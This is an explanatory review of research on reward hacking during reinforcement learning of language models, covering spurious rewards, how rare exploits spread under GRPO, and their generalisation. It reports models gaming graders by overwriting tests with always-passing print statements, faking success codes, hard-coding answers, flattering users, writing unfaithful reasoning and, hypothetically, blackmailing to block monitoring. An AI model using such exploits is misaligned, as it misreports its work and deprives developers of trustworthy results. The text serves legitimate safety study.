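Gupta and Joshi, whose survey covers work up to September 2026, call theory the field's largest gap. Rad and colleagues' equations describe random errors under group-relative updates, but Gupta and Joshi found no equivalent for errors that depend on the answer and that a model can exploit. One existing result shows that, in an idealised setting, GRPO training with any pass-or-fail reward raises the probability of success above that of the initial model. Gupta and Joshi note that "success" here means whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives. The result does not establish how the accepted answers will divide between correct work and exploits.

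Moya and colleagues address that division by sorting answers into correct ones, hacks (wrong answers that the verifier accepts) and rejected ones. They then track the three groups as training makes the verifier more likely to accept the model's answers. If a model begins with 20% correct answers and 5% hacks, and ends with 15% and 60%, its training reward has tripled while its accuracy has fallen by a quarter. They attribute the growth of hacks to updates that are biased towards hacks and to probability leaking from correct answers to hacks.

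Their equations describe training that follows the gradient of the expected reward. GRPO also divides by the spread of rewards in each group, which changes how much weight easy and hard tasks receive, so the results may not carry over unchanged to a mixture of tasks. The equations also don't give a tolerable share of exploitable environments, because that share depends on how strongly an update on one answer affects the others, which has to be measured for each model. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trains models against imperfect verifiers while an exact one records the true reward at every step, and offers an audit meant to identify a dangerous verifier before training begins.

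## Why models can improve on random or wrong rewards

When J is zero, Rad and colleagues' equations predict that the model only drifts. Yet *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that random rewards raised a model's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Most explanations hold that training brought out something the model had picked up in pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns to predict text. Researchers disagree about whether that was a useful habit, a store of memorised answers or a more general ability.

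### Five rewards, from correct to random

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, with GRPO for 300 steps. They changed only what earned a reward of 1 between runs. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| Reward | What earned a 1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The right answer | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | The untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | +27.1 |
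| Incorrect | The majority answer, on questions where it was wrong | +24.1 |
| Random | Half of all rollouts, chosen by chance | +21.4 |
| Format | Any answer in the required box | +13.8 |

The gains were smaller on newer questions. On the 2024 AIME competition, random and incorrect rewards each added 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct ones. On the 2025 competition, which took place after the models' training data ended, correct rewards did clearly better than the others, which changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

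Other models responded differently. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with every reward except the random one. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little from random or incorrect rewards, or got worse.

Shao and colleagues suggest two reasons why rewarding incorrect answers can still improve a model. First, many wrong answers come from mostly sound reasoning. Second, a rollout can match a wrong answer only if it ends in a readable answer. Zhu and Kang's results fit the second reason, because training with wrong answer keys worked about as well as rewarding any answer in the required box.

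Gains from random rewards are harder to explain. If most rewarded rollouts are correct, most penalised ones are too, so GRPO's advantages average out to zero and this can't account for the gains. The frequency of rewards also hardly mattered. Even when only one rollout in 1,000 received a reward of 1, the model eventually gained 15 to 20 points, although about 98% of its groups of 16 would have contained no reward and produced no update.

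### The habit of writing code

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers to MATH-500, even though it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. After training with random rewards, up to 95.6% of answers contained code. Across the rewards, 58.3% of the gain came from problems where the model switched from words to code.

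Shao and colleagues tested whether the code caused the improvement. When they made the untrained model begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose by 15.0 points. The same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points. When they rewarded any answer that contained "python", Qwen2.5-Math-7B was writing code in more than 99% of its answers within 20 steps, and its accuracy also rose. A similar reward destroyed accuracy in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B's solutions were usually better when they included code.

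Code does not explain all of the gains. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from answers containing Python, the format reward no longer helped, but the incorrect reward raised MATH-500 scores as much as before. They mention less repetitive writing as another habit that training may have strengthened.

### Whether clipping strengthens existing habits

Shao and colleagues propose that GRPO's clipping rule can cause a preference for code even when the rewards are random. Training makes several updates from each batch of rollouts, and clipping limits how far these updates can move a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a positive advantage stops raising a token's probability once it is more than 20% above its old value, but a negative advantage can still lower it. The reverse happens once the probability has fallen by more than 20%. Clipping therefore tends to pull the probability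 back toward its old value after it has drifted too far in either direction.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2025) illustrates why clipping favours likely tokens. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits at 0.4 and 0.6 and can cross either. A token with a probability of 0.85 would have to rise above 1.02 to cross its upper limit, which is impossible, so clipping can raise its probability after a fall but never lower it after a rise. Over many updates, this small asymmetry would strengthen whatever the model was already likely to write.

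Shao and colleagues trained models without clipping, either by turning it off in the training code or by making only one update per batch. Over 650 steps, random rewards then gave no reliable improvement and no steady increase in the models' use of code. Results varied greatly between runs, though, and some runs improved by chance. The first version of their paper offered clipping as a hypothesis, but the February 2026 revision presents it as the explanation.

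Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found nearly the opposite. They used the same model and similar settings, but their runs often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They calculated that the rest of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and concluded that clipping is too weak for the model to learn anything from it.

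That calculation is weaker evidence than the runs because it compares only the sizes of the two parts. With random rewards, the larger part averages out to zero, while a small push in a constant direction adds up. The runs are direct evidence that clipping isn't necessary for the improvement. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

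Chen and colleagues also tested whether models improve simply by becoming more certain. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over outputs, and earlier studies had raised scores by reducing it. With random rewards, clipping lowered entropy and removing clipping could raise it, but accuracy improved in some runs with clipping and in some without. Greater certainty helps if the model already favours correct answers, but can entrench its mistakes otherwise.

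### Memorised test questions

Wu and colleagues argue that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the MATH-500 test. When they gave it the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. Llama3.1-8B reproduced 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, Qwen reproduced none of the problems and answered 2.0% correctly.

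The way researchers presented the questions helps explain why the model started at only 49.4% if it had memorised so many answers. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, a set of markers that separates the user's message from the model's reply, sharply lowered the base model's accuracy. Much of the apparent gain from training only restored the score the model achieved without the template.

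Prompts alone can have a large effect on this model's scores. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao and colleagues report that, without any training, a prompt unrelated to the task improved Qwen's MATH-500 performance by 19.4% over its default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that anyone who claims reinforcement learning has improved reasoning should at least show that it beats ordinary prompting of the untrained model.

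Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions with five or ten steps, such as nested fractions and powers, to rule out memorisation. They trained on 700 problems of each length and tested on 300 others. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain. Rewarding only wrong answers quickly destroyed the model's accuracy.

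This is good evidence that random rewards do not teach arithmetic to this model. It doesn't prove that memorisation caused the gains on MATH-500, because the model may have fewer existing habits that help with long arithmetic. The comparison also changed more than the accuracy of the rewards, since the correct reward gave partial credit for near misses while the random one was always 0 or 1.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorised answers inside the trained model. They measured perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probability to a text. As Qwen trained with incorrect rewards, the perplexity of MATH-500 answers fell, but the perplexity of the full text, including the questions, rose. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. Yan and colleagues take this as a sign that Qwen was learning a shortcut from familiar questions to stored answers while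 getting worse at modelling language in general.

They then copied internal activations from the trained model into the untrained one, layer by layer, to see which layers restored the correct answers. Layers 18 to 20 appeared to trigger the retrieval, and later layers adapted to it. Strengthening or weakening particular neurons there raised or lowered the model's performance on contaminated questions.

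The way the questions were selected weakens this evidence. Yan and colleagues treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, but the model could also have improved by formatting its answers better or using code more. On LiveMathBench, where they found no sign of memorisation, accuracy still rose slightly, and the same questions improved under correct, incorrect and random rewards. They attribute this gain to formatting and latent ability, so even their account allows for causes other than memorisation.

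### Whether stronger models benefit more

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards do less damage to a model that is usually right. If *n* of the *G* rollouts in a group are correct, correct grading puts their combined reward above the group mean by

*n × (G − n) ÷ G*

Chen and colleagues show that the average damage from random rewards equals the number of correct rollouts times the number of incorrect ones, divided by the group size. In a group of 16, that is 4 when eight rollouts are correct and 1.75 when 14 are, so the damage shrinks as a model goes from half right to mostly right.

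But the formula also shows that random rewards destroy the entire signal on average. The damage is just as small when only two rollouts are correct as when 14 are. The mathematical model can explain why scores fluctuate less in strong language models, but it doesn't explain why they rise.

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a Llama model trained on a stronger model's outputs improved with random rewards, so the effect is not limited to Qwen. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve as much as the 7-billion-parameter version. The researchers also conclude that contamination cannot explain the effect, but they mention that both the Llama base model and the stronger model show contamination on MATH-500, so their result does not rule it out.

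### Using random rewards as a probe

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used random rewards as a measuring tool. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, so any improvement must come from the model, its prompts or chance. They studied saved copies of OLMo-2-7B from successive points in its training, using newly generated word problems that the model could not have memorised.

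Early in pretraining, after 34 billion tokens, neither correct nor random rewards added more than half a point on average. By the end of pretraining, the model solved only 2.5% of the problems, but correct rewards added 79.5 points and random rewards added 4.3. Shortly after the start of mid-training, a later stage with more carefully chosen data, random rewards added 26.8 points to a starting score of 13.5%.

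The runs behind this average varied widely. Four of the eight reached between 59.0% and 77.5% and accounted for most of the gain. Across twelve copies from mid-training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points in only three.

Mao and colleagues also tested whether the difference came from the rollouts. They trained the copy from the end of pretraining and the one from early mid-training on identical rollouts with identical random rewards, in 16 runs per combination.

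| Rollouts written by | Model trained | Score before | Average gain | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| End of pretraining | Early mid-training | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Early mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Early mid-training | Early mid-training | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later copy gained more from the same rollouts, so the share of correct answers among them can't fully explain the improvement. Something in the later copy made it respond more to the same updates.

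The prompts also mattered. Mao and colleagues replaced each question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. With random rewards, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When they removed the instruction too, no run scored above 23%. The request for mathematical reasoning was enough to bring out behaviour that training could then strengthen.

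Memorised questions cannot explain gains on newly generated problems, so these results are evidence that contamination is not the whole explanation. Developers would still need a verifier to obtain the highest scores, because those come from the best of many runs, and identifying the best run requires grading its answers correctly.

The explanations are compatible, since the same model may have memorised some answers, apply a useful habit inconsistently, and lose points because of an awkward prompt. Contamination is the best-supported explanation for Qwen's gains on MATH-500, but Mao and colleagues' results show that large gains can also occur without it. The role of clipping is the least settled.

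### Whether reinforcement learning teaches or brings out abilities

Shao and colleagues see their results as support for a broader hypothesis, that reinforcement learning, at least on the scale of open research, mostly brings out abilities a model acquired in pretraining. The main evidence comes from pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*,

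*pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ*

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Pass@k with a large k therefore shows whether a model can solve a problem at all, even if it rarely does.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) used this measure to compare trained models with the base models they started from. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with many. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made the models more likely to reach solutions the base models could already produce, but had narrowed the range of problems the trained models could solve.

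Suppose an untrained model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves one of them 90% of the time and the other never. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 5% to 45%. But if it gets 64 attempts at each problem, its average chance of solving a problem at least once falls from 96% to 50%. The models that Zhu and Kang trained on wrong answer keys showed the same pattern.

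A large k can also overstate a model's ability, because checking only the final answer gives credit for lucky guesses. Wu and colleagues saw Llama give the right answer to a competition problem after faulty reasoning. Such accidents become more likely with hundreds of attempts per problem.

Another objection is that the training runs were too short to produce new abilities. *ProRL* (Liu et al., 2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a varied set of tasks. The trained model outperformed its starting model over a wide range of k, including on some tasks that the starting model failed however many attempts it had. Wu and colleagues also found that training with correct rewards on clean arithmetic made Qwen2.5-Math-7B do better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model, though 16 attempts are too few to show what the untrained model could not do.

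Mao and colleagues' results make it harder to tell whether rewards teach a model new abilities or bring out ones it already has. Two copies of OLMo-2-7B both initially solved 3.5% of problems, but after training with the same correct rewards, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other reached 55%. Pretraining had evidently prepared them differently. However, the copy from the end of pretraining gained almost nothing from random rewards and 79.5 points from correct ones, so a model can have a latent ability and still need correct rewards to bring it out.

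The dispute was still unresolved in October 2026. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that random rewards may only have taught the model to choose its outputs more reliably, without adding knowledge. They suggest pass@k tests of models trained on random rewards as a next step.

### Consequences for flawed graders

These results suggest that experiments on noisy rewards need a run with random rewards, because without one we can't tell whether the verifier's feedback improved the model or the model would have improved anyway. In Shao and colleagues' figures, only 7.7 of the 29.1 points gained from correct rewards depended on the rewards being correct. Suppose training with a faulty verifier gains 25 points in the same setting. That looks like 86% of the benefit of correct rewards, but it is only 3.6 points more than random rewards achieve, or 47% of the 7.7. This calculation assumes that the two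 kinds of gain add up, which nobody has established.

Several of the studies of random grading errors pass this check. Models trained with a J of zero ended well below their starting score on average in Plesner and colleagues' experiment, and barely improved in Rad and colleagues' experiment. The gains at lower error rates in those experiments therefore depended on information in the rewards.

Training can also bring out latent behaviour that the developer does not want. Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from writing code in 65% of its answers to almost all of them in only 20 training steps, because it could already write code and training only had to make it do so more often. A model that learned in pretraining how programmers special-case a test or hard-code an expected result could adopt those exploits just as readily if a grader rewarded them.

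None of these experiments measured cheating, so any conclusion about it is an inference from how training affects other habits. The comparison is also limited because the models already wrote code often, while most exploits are uncommon. If clipping does strengthen habits under random rewards, it favours habits a model already shows often, so random grading errors alone give little reason to expect a rare exploit to spread.

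## How a rare exploit becomes a model's usual behaviour

A rare exploit can spread if the verifier rewards it every time the model uses it. The model first has to discover the exploit by chance. Training then reinforces it, which makes the model more likely to find it again, and it may eventually replace honest attempts. In some experiments with small models, this took fewer than 50 training steps, while in others the exploit stayed rare throughout training.

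### Discovery

If the model uses an exploit in a share *p* of its rollouts, the chance that a group of *G* rollouts contains at least one use is

*chance of discovery = 1 − (1 − p)ᴳ*

In one coding environment, Qwen3-4B overwrote the tests, or tried to, in 0.09% of its rollouts before training. At that rate, about 1.4% of groups of 16 rollouts would contain such a rollout. With 16 groups per step, training would produce about 23 of these groups in the first 100 steps, even if the rate never rose.

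Very rare exploits can turn up in a long training run. If a model had a one-in-a-million chance of using an exploit in each rollout, and every task allowed it, the 5.3 million rollouts that trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero would include about five uses. Testing the model beforehand would probably miss such an exploit. A developer who samples 3,300 rollouts and finds no exploit can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 0.09%.

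A model's first uses of an exploit may not be deliberate. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, fine-tuned the open model GPT-OSS-20B on example solutions that exploited flawed graders, rather than training it with rewards, then tested it on other kinds of flaw. At the first checkpoint, two of about 10,000 attempts were exploits. At a slightly later checkpoint, 62.5% of a set of 56 exploits followed reasoning that contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass". Later in training, when exploits were much more common, that share was 16.7%. The early exploits looked like ordinary attempts that happened to match a flaw in the grader, and more complicated exploits appeared only later.

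EleutherAI also tried to estimate how often exploits occur when they are too rare to count directly. It began the model's reasoning with text that leads towards an exploit, then corrected for how unlikely the model was to write that text itself. Early in training, the estimates were between hundreds and around 100,000 times too low, partly because most of the real exploits occurred without such reasoning.

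### Reinforcement

Suppose a task is too hard for the model, so 15 of its 16 rollouts fail honestly and one earns the reward through an exploit. The mean reward is 1/16 and the standard deviation is √15 ÷ 16. The exploit's advantage is therefore (15/16) ÷ (√15/16) = √15, or about 3.9. In general,

*advantage of a lone rewarded rollout = √(G − 1)*

Each failed rollout has an advantage of only −0.26. As the exploit becomes more common, each use of it gets a smaller advantage, but many more groups contain at least one use. The table shows the combined effect for groups of 16 on tasks the model never solves honestly. The last column is the total advantage of the exploits in a group, averaged over all groups, including those that produce no update.

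| Rollouts that use the exploit | Groups that contain both exploits and failures | Total advantage of exploits per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 1.4% | 0.06 |
| 1% | 15% | 0.6 |
| 10% | 81% | 4.1 |
| 50% | 100% | 7.7 |
| 90% | 81% | 4.1 |
| 99% | 15% | 0.6 |

When the exploit becomes about 11 times as common, going from 0.09% to 1% of rollouts, training also pushes the model towards it about 11 times as strongly. Growth should therefore be hard to see for a long time and then very fast. It slows again near the end, when most groups contain only exploits.

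Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, trained Qwen3-4B in the same test-overwriting environment. Without any countermeasure, the share of its rollouts that were hacks rose from 0.09% to 24.2% in 80 steps. That is about eight doublings, or one every ten steps on average.

The table shows how strongly training favours the exploit, but not how many steps it takes for the exploit to become the model's usual behaviour. That number also depends on the learning rate and on how much an update on one task changes the model's behaviour on others.

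### Takeover by a hidden keyword

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) tracks exploits from their first appearance until they become the model's usual behaviour. The company sells training services, and the article also promotes a programme of sponsored runs on its platform. Each run costs less than a dollar and takes about 30 minutes, so others can check the experiments.

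The company trained Llama-3.2-1B for 100 steps on short writing tasks and secretly rewarded a particular word. The word stands in for an exploit because it is unrelated to the task, and a program can count it without error. In the first experiment, the prompt asked only for a story about an ancient forest.

| Rewarded word | Stories containing it before training | Steps until half of the stories contained it |
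|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Prime Intellect concludes that no exploit is too rare to take over and that rarity only delays it. Its figures support a weaker claim, because the rarest word, "Tuesday", started at 0.16%, far above one in a million, and the model had few other ways to earn reward. All six starting rates are multiples of 1/640, so the rate for "Tuesday" may come from a single story.

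The delay also grows faster than the company suggests when it writes that the effect of rarity flattens out below 1%. The fivefold drop in frequency from "forgotten" to "midnight" added seven steps, while the roughly threefold drop from "midnight" to "ocean" added 26. This fits the arithmetic above, in which a rare exploit gets both fewer chances and a weaker total push.

Rewarding the word "Tuesday" also changed the rest of the stories. As "Tuesday" spread, the share of stories containing "iron" rose by 20 percentage points and the share containing "seven" rose by 12. Training reinforces the whole rollout, so whatever tends to accompany the exploit spreads with it.

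In further experiments, the model had to follow explicit writing rules while the hidden reward was for using the word "silver". Almost no responses contained the word at first. Its share then rose to about half over roughly 20 steps and kept growing. The hidden reward varied most within groups when 34% to 58% of responses contained the word. A reward of 0 or 1 always varies most when the two values are equally common, so this peak comes when the exploit has already spread to about half of responses, which is too late for an early warning.

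### When honest success is scarce

When *k* rollouts in a group earn the reward, each of them has the advantage

*√((G − k) ÷ k)*

If an exploit is the only successful attempt in a group of 16, its advantage is 3.9. If seven honest solutions also succeed, the exploit's advantage falls to 1.0, and training reinforces each honest solution just as strongly as the exploit. Li and colleagues give the same formula with a slightly different standard deviation, which makes a lone exploit's advantage 3.75.

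They tested whether this mattered in practice by giving a stronger verifier a limited number of checks and penalising the exploits it caught. When they checked the groups with the fewest rewarded rollouts first, hacking fell to nearly zero within about ten steps in all three runs. When they checked groups in random order, with the same penalty and budget rule, hacks still made up 36% to 52% of rollouts late in training. Groups with few rewarded rollouts evidently drove much of the growth in hacking.

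*Kevin* (2025) describes the problem in training models to write kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. A 7-billion-parameter model often copied or called the reference program instead of writing its own. It could not write working kernels itself, so hacked ones were probably the only rollouts with a positive reward. The researchers switched to a more capable 32-billion-parameter model, but it also found an exploit on harder tasks. It rewrote the simple operations and used the standard library for the computationally demanding ones, which were the main purpose of the tasks.

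Prime Intellect varied the difficulty of the writing rules while keeping the prompt and the hidden reward the same. When the model had to pass every check to earn any credit for the writing, it almost never succeeded, and the hidden word, "silver", appeared in half of the responses by step 38. Reaching that level took 77 steps when the model earned partial credit for each of seven checks and could steadily improve, and 47 steps when one very easy check earned full marks. If the model always passes a task, only the hidden word creates differences in reward between rollouts, so easy tasks can also make the exploit spread faster. The company gives only one figure per setting, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

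Prime Intellect tried to block the exploit by adding a rule against the letter "v", so a response containing "silver" could no longer get a perfect score. But the rule also made the visible task harder, and the word spread more readily. When a system prompt forbade writing about metals, the takeover also came earlier, at step 41 instead of step 64, perhaps because the prompt contained related words. The difference was smaller in a 3-billion-parameter model (step 53 instead of 66).

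Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, found that an exploit can fail at first, become less common and then become the model's usual behaviour. They trained Phi-4-mini, which has 4 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-3B on medium and hard programming problems. A program received a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing all the tests. The models could overwrite the test function, though the prompt didn't suggest it.

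In roughly the first ten steps, many rollouts rewrote the tests, but with checks that the model's own program failed. The models then tried to solve the problems, mostly without success. From about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests and replaced the checks with print statements, which always pass. This happened in all five runs of each model. By the end, Phi hacked 99.9% of test problems when it could rewrite the tests, and Llama 78.9%. Without access to the tests, Phi solved only 1.2% of problems, compared with 15.2% for a version trained without the loophole.

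Wu and Tang then varied how much reward the models could earn honestly. Given easy and medium problems, Phi kept solving them and never returned to hacking. Llama solved fewer of them and did return to hacking. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update. The lower the limit, the sooner both models went back to hacking. Because the limit changed the reward but not the problems, this is good evidence that hacking takes over sooner when honest reward is scarce.

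The early failures also show that attempted and successful exploits can occur at very different rates. Someone inspecting these models at step 20 would have seen hacking decline, even though the version that later became dominant had hardly appeared.

### Reliability, group size and the drift penalty

In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, the "python" loophole did not become the models' usual behaviour when it worked only half the time, because the models learned to solve more than half of the sums. On a task that the model solves only 10% of the time, an exploit that works half the time could still become usual.

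Exploits of a judge model can take much longer to spread than an exploit that uses a hidden keyword. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which eight biases were planted in a judge. Models in training learned to exploit six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two. They took longer to learn to exploit biases with a weaker connection to the task.

Larger groups increase both the chance that an exploit appears and the advantage it receives. An exploit that occurs in 0.09% of rollouts appears in 0.7% of groups of eight and 5.6% of groups of 64. If no other rollout in the group succeeds, its advantage is 2.6 in the smaller group and 7.9 in the larger. But a larger group is more likely to include correct rollouts, which reduce that advantage. If the model solves the task 5% of the time, a group of 64 typically contains about three correct rollouts, and the exploit's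 advantage falls to about 3.9.

The drift penalty can stop a takeover, though only if it is strong. If the penalty has a weight of β, an exploit earns 1 and a failure earns 0, the best model under this penalty satisfies

*odds of the exploit after training = odds before training × e^(1/β)*

For an exploit that starts at 0.09%, a β of 0.2 limits the final rate to about 12%, while a β of 0.1 lets it reach 95%. Wu and Tang used a β of 0.001, which practically does not limit the final rate. The formula assumes that training maximises plain reward, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which enlarges the effect of rare successes and weakens the penalty further. A strong penalty also holds back rare correct solutions exactly as much as rare exploits.

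A higher penalty may also make exploits harder to recognise. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* compares training runs of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model with the penalty coefficient, β, set to 0 and to 0.02. With the higher penalty, the model's written reasoning was more often unfaithful to what it was doing.

### Exploits learned from another model's examples

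A model can learn an exploit by imitation. Developers often begin by training a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions, a step called distillation, and those solutions may include exploits. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters with an arithmetic puzzle. The model must combine a few given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. It returns one file with its solution and another with the tests, and it can change either.

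Eight models were first trained by reinforcement learning alone. Two of them, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack, while the other six got better at the puzzle. Qwen2.5-3B hacked by changing the target. Given the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10 and a target of 57, it reached 175 after a few attempts, then wrote 175 in the solution file as the new target.

Khalifa and colleagues then collected solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated when it could not find an answer. They kept the 15,599 solutions that passed the tests, as developers commonly do, including about 1.2% that were hacks. This time, the six models that had not learned to hack imitated this collection before reinforcement learning.

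All six models began reinforcement learning with a hacking rate near zero, but two of them, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, reached 80% to 90% during training. As they hacked more, they became less able to solve the puzzle honestly. Llama-3.1-8B, of similar size, never learned to hack, and two smaller models stayed below 20%. When the researchers removed the hacks from the collection and retrained Qwen2.5-7B, hacking stayed near zero, so the 1.2% was the cause. The examples had also taught Qwen2.5-7B a particular exploit. It almost always rewrote the test file to accept any answer, whereas the model that had learned to hack on its own changed the target.

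More concentrated examples had a stronger effect. In a further test with three smaller models, the researchers kept the collection at 2,000 solutions and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them hacks. Llama-3.2-3B eventually hacked in about 80% of rollouts at all three levels, and the share of hacks in the collection affected only how soon it reached that rate. After imitating the larger collection, it had hacked in less than 20% of rollouts, even though that collection contained about 187 hacks, compared with 100 at the 5% level. The larger collection also contained many more honest solutions, which may have made honest success more common.

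Similarly, Qwen2.5-3B hacked in about 60% of rollouts when trained by reinforcement learning alone, but in only about 19% after imitating a collection of examples, 5% of which were hacks. Examples from a stronger model can spread an exploit, but they can also teach a model to do the task without it.

### Why some models hardly learned to hack

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports a largely unsuccessful attempt to produce reward hacking. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, from inserting a certain comment to altering the inputs the grader uses to compute the expected answers. Each kind had its own flawed verifier, and a secure verifier measured true success. The problem descriptions contained hints that could in principle let a model work out the exploit.

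The group mainly trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters and tried many variations, including second attempts with feedback and different mixtures of exploits. The models learned to hack very slowly or not at all, unless they were prompted to look for exploits. In one example run, the gap between the flawed and secure verifiers' rewards grew about five times more slowly than the reward. This gap overstates the hacking because it also includes honest programs with bugs that weak tests missed.

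The choice of model can't fully explain this. Wu and Tang trained the same model, Qwen3-8B, in their test-overwriting environment, and its final hack rate was 75.2%. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* presents three environments in which Qwen3-4B learns to hack, including a medical chat where the model earns reward by telling users what they want to hear.

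A more likely explanation is the variety of exploits. In Wu and Tang's environment, the same exploit works on every problem, while EleutherAI's exploits each worked on only a fraction of the problems. Suppose a step has 256 rollouts, spread evenly over 26 kinds of flaw, and the model uses each exploit in 0.09% of the rollouts where it would work. The model would then use a particular exploit about once every 113 steps, compared with once every four or five steps if one exploit worked on every problem. Many training runs would end before the model had used that exploit two or three times.

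Reward from honest work probably mattered too. EleutherAI chose Qwen3 models because they were fairly strong programmers, and the reward in the example run rose mostly through honest work. EleutherAI's runs may also have been too short for the exploit to spread. Prime Intellect's model needed about 100 steps to put "Tuesday" in half of its stories, even though no other behaviour earned reward. If that run had stopped much earlier, the exploit could have appeared not to spread.

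Published experiments in which an exploit took over are not a fair sample of ordinary training, because researchers who want to study hacking look for settings that produce it. Wu and Tang deliberately gave their models access to the tests, and EleutherAI switched models after a negative result. These experiments show that an exploit can take over within a few dozen steps, but not how often this happens by accident.

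EleutherAI switched to a model from a fine-tuning experiment that separated the ability to hack from the tendency to do so. The experiment trained several models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 other kinds. When prompted for exploits, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B each found about 35% of them. Without that prompt, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of the problems, while Qwen exploited fewer than 5%. A model like GPT-OSS may develop a general habit of looking for exploits as it discovers different ones. A model like Qwen would have to learn each exploit separately, and a rare one might never get enough reinforcement.

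## Whether cheating learned in training spreads to other behaviour

The danger of a model learning to cheat on flawed tasks depends on how far the behaviour spreads. A model that has learned to overwrite the test file in a set of programming exercises might do the same in programming tasks it has never seen. It might also use exploits it never practised, such as flattering a judge model, or misbehave where there is no grader to fool, for example by blackmailing someone to stop a company from installing a monitoring system. Experiments regularly find models using the same exploit on new tasks and often find them using new exploits, but results conflict on whether cheating leads to misbehaviour unrelated to grading.

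### The same exploit on new tasks

Wu and Tang's Phi-4-mini rewrote the tests on almost every new problem, so it had evidently learned a routine that works on any problem of that kind.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained GPT-OSS-20B on coding environments with exploits, then tested it on tasks less similar to its training. They used ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so honest solutions always fail and every pass is a hack. The hack rate rose from 3% to 38% on tasks adapted from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, but only slightly on tasks adapted from SWE-bench. Cheating therefore does not reliably spread even to other coding tasks.

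The environments came from *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, in which Yudelson and Ivanov tried to prevent any single exploit from working everywhere. In one environment, they varied the tests so that each task seemed to need its own exploit, but GPT-OSS-120B found one that worked on every task. The model replaced the system's command shell with a dummy program that always returns a success code, which bypassed the tests. This did not become the model's main exploit, though Yudelson and Ivanov think it might have with longer training.

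### New exploits

Khalifa and colleagues tested whether models that had learned to hack their arithmetic puzzle would also cheat on ordinary programming problems from HumanEval and a LeetCode collection. They showed the models up to three test cases per problem and hid the rest. A judge model flagged solutions that copied values from the visible tests or returned fixed answers. The models that had hacked the puzzle also wrote solutions of this kind, although they had used different exploits in training.

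Cheating learned on one kind of grader can also spread to very different ones. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that training on gaming code tests raised a model's rate of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training on sycophancy raised its rate of gaming code tests from 4.2% to 28.3%. Neither kind of training rewarded the other behaviour.

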